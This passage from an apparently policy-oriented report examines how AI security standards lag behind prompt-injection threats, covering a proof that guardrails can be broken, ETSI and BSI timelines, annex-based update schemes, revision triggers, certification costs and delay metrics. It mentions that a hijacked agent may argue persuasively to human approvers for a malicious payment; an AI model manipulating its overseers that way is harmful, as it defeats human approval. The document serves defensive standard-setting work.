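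Vassilev adds a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This version has a gap, because in one of its two cases the chosen statement is false, so a checker that fails to prove it hasn't missed anything true. The paper's practical point about the number of possible prompts is more persuasive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so no developer can test them all.

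The proof gives little direct support to continuous updating. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so it would still be breakable even on the broad reading. The case for updating rests on Vassilev's separate observation that a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford, and Vassilev concedes that this "may be expensive". The proof doesn't show how much each update adds to an attacker's costs.

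Tests and incidents are better evidence. In the American hijacking study, attacks tailored to the model succeeded far more often than published ones. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that prompt injection became a recurring problem in working systems during 2025. These findings justify requiring companies to keep testing and updating their defences, whether or not one accepts the theorem.

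Vassilev also recommends limiting the impact of attacks and recovering quickly, which is useful even if the guardrails never improve. Human approval is one way to limit the impact, though the German BSI warned that a manipulated chatbot may argue convincingly for a malicious action. A clerk who approves an agent's payments should therefore see the account details from the payment system itself, not just the agent's explanation.

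### Ways to shorten the delay

Drafting standards while evidence is still arriving would reduce the delay most. ETSI published a specification in April 2025. If it had started drafting one from the German countermeasures in July 2023 and taken a year, it would have finished about nine months earlier. Several other methods would help keep the text current afterwards.

A standard can keep its requirements stable by putting the details that change in annexes. The US standard for encryption modules, FIPS 140-2, came out in 2001 with its approved algorithms in a separate annex. NIST could update the annex without reopening the standard, which it didn't replace until 2019.

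ETSI already has some of what it needs to do the same. EN 304 223 refers to its separate guide and conformity test document without a date or version number, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version. But the standard lists both documents as optional reading, so a company can ignore every update to them and still comply.

A committee could instead require companies to test their agents against "every attack on the current list" and make the list a mandatory, undated reference. When researchers found a new way to hide instructions, the editors would add it to the list without changing the requirement. This would give the editors considerable power over who passes, so the committee should be able to overturn their decisions. The method is harder to use in a harmonised standard, because the legal benefit depends on the version the European Commission has cited.

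Publishing a quick specification before the full standard can reduce the delay. ETSI's Technical Specification gave companies a usable text 34 weeks before the European Standard. The early version had faults, including its long list of mandatory outside documents, but the committee could correct them before the national vote. Guidance can be even faster. The German warning came 21 weeks after the paper on indirect prompt injection, with an English translation three days later. The same office revised its broader paper on language models within a year, as the version history in Alt, Ibisch and colleagues' *Generative AI Models* (2023) shows.

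ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years. If it had published an AI security standard the day before Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, the first compulsory review might not have come until September 2027. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. A list of attacks for testing probably needs a scheduled review every six months, although many reviews should end with no change.

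Standards can name events that trigger a revision. For example, a 2021 CISA directive required US civilian agencies to fix any flaw that CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so each entry created new work without a new directive. But entries needed a CVE number, so the catalogue would miss most weaknesses in AI models.

EN 304 223 has triggers too, but they apply to companies. An organisation must review its security training and update it, for example when a substantial new AI threat emerges, and a developer should retest a system after a major update. Nothing in the text obliges ETSI to reopen the standard itself. A committee could commit to a review within 60 days of either of these events:

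- Two independent laboratories defeat a required control on models from at least three developers.
- Investigators confirm a serious incident at a company that had correctly applied the relevant controls.

The first event would reveal a failing control before criminals exploit it widely. The second is stronger evidence but comes after someone has been harmed.

### The cost of frequent revision

Organisations need time to adjust to a new standard. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223. Slovenia's standards body published its version on 6 January, but a company working in several countries might have to wait for the slowest national body. If ETSI issued a new edition every December, all the national versions would be in place for only about ten weeks before the next edition.

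Each new edition also requires changes to other documents. ETSI would have to check its guide and conformity tests, and the British government would have to revise its Code to match. Certifiers have to retrain auditors and rewrite their procedures. When ISO revised its main information security standard in 2022, certified organisations had three years to switch, nearly as long as the time between the first public examples of prompt injection and its coverage in the European Standard.

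A changeable annex could save companies money. In an invented example, 1,000 companies hold a certificate and a full reassessment costs each £20,000. A new edition every year would cost them £20 million a year in total, compared with £4 million a year for one every five years. Adding two short tests a year against an updated list of attacks, at £2,000 per test, would cost another £4 million a year. The total of £8 million is less than half the cost of annual editions, and companies would test against new attacks twice as often.

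The saving disappears if every addition to the list forces companies to redesign their products. Small firms would suffer most, and some might drop certification or treat it as paperwork. The editors should add an attack only if it works on systems in use and the existing tests would miss it. Companies could have six months to pass most new tests, but much less time for attacks that criminals are already using. Certificates should state which version of the list the company passed, so that buyers don't mistake an old result for a current one.

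### Measuring whether scanning works

An agency could report the time from the first logged signal of a threat to the first published control, with separate figures for guidance and formal requirements. For indirect prompt injection, the guidance figure would be 21 weeks, from the February 2023 paper to the German warning. The agency would list the time to a requirement for human approval as still running.

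Delay figures need to include unfinished cases. Suppose an agency has followed five threats. Three led to controls after 6, 10 and 14 months, and two are still open after 30 and 40 months, with no progress. The average for the finished cases is 10 months, but the median for all five is 14. An agency that reported only finished cases could improve its score by abandoning difficult threats.

Judging an agency only on speed would also reward it for proposing a control for every alarming paper. The agency should therefore publish its false alarms alongside its delays, and say whether each control came before or after the first real attack. The post-quantum standards came before any known attack, while the European Standard on AI came more than three years after the first hijacked bot.

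The share of new incidents that existing controls already covered would show whether the agency is working on the right threats. An incident should count as covered only if, on the day it happened, a published control addressed the method of attack and an auditor could have checked that control. Without the second condition, the share would always be 100%, because the European Standard's requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" would cover every incident.

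Suppose a country records 40 attacks on AI systems in a year. Investigators establish the method used in 25 of them, and published controls covered 15 of those 25, or 60%. Because the methods used in the other 15 attacks are unknown, the share of all 40 attacks that the controls covered could be anywhere from 37.5% to 75%. The agency should publish that range, because a narrower range the following year would show that investigations had improved.

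It should also find out whether the victims in the 15 covered cases had applied the controls. If 12 had not, the country needs better adoption more than faster standards. The other three cases would be more worrying because the controls failed, and a committee with named triggers for review would have to review those controls.
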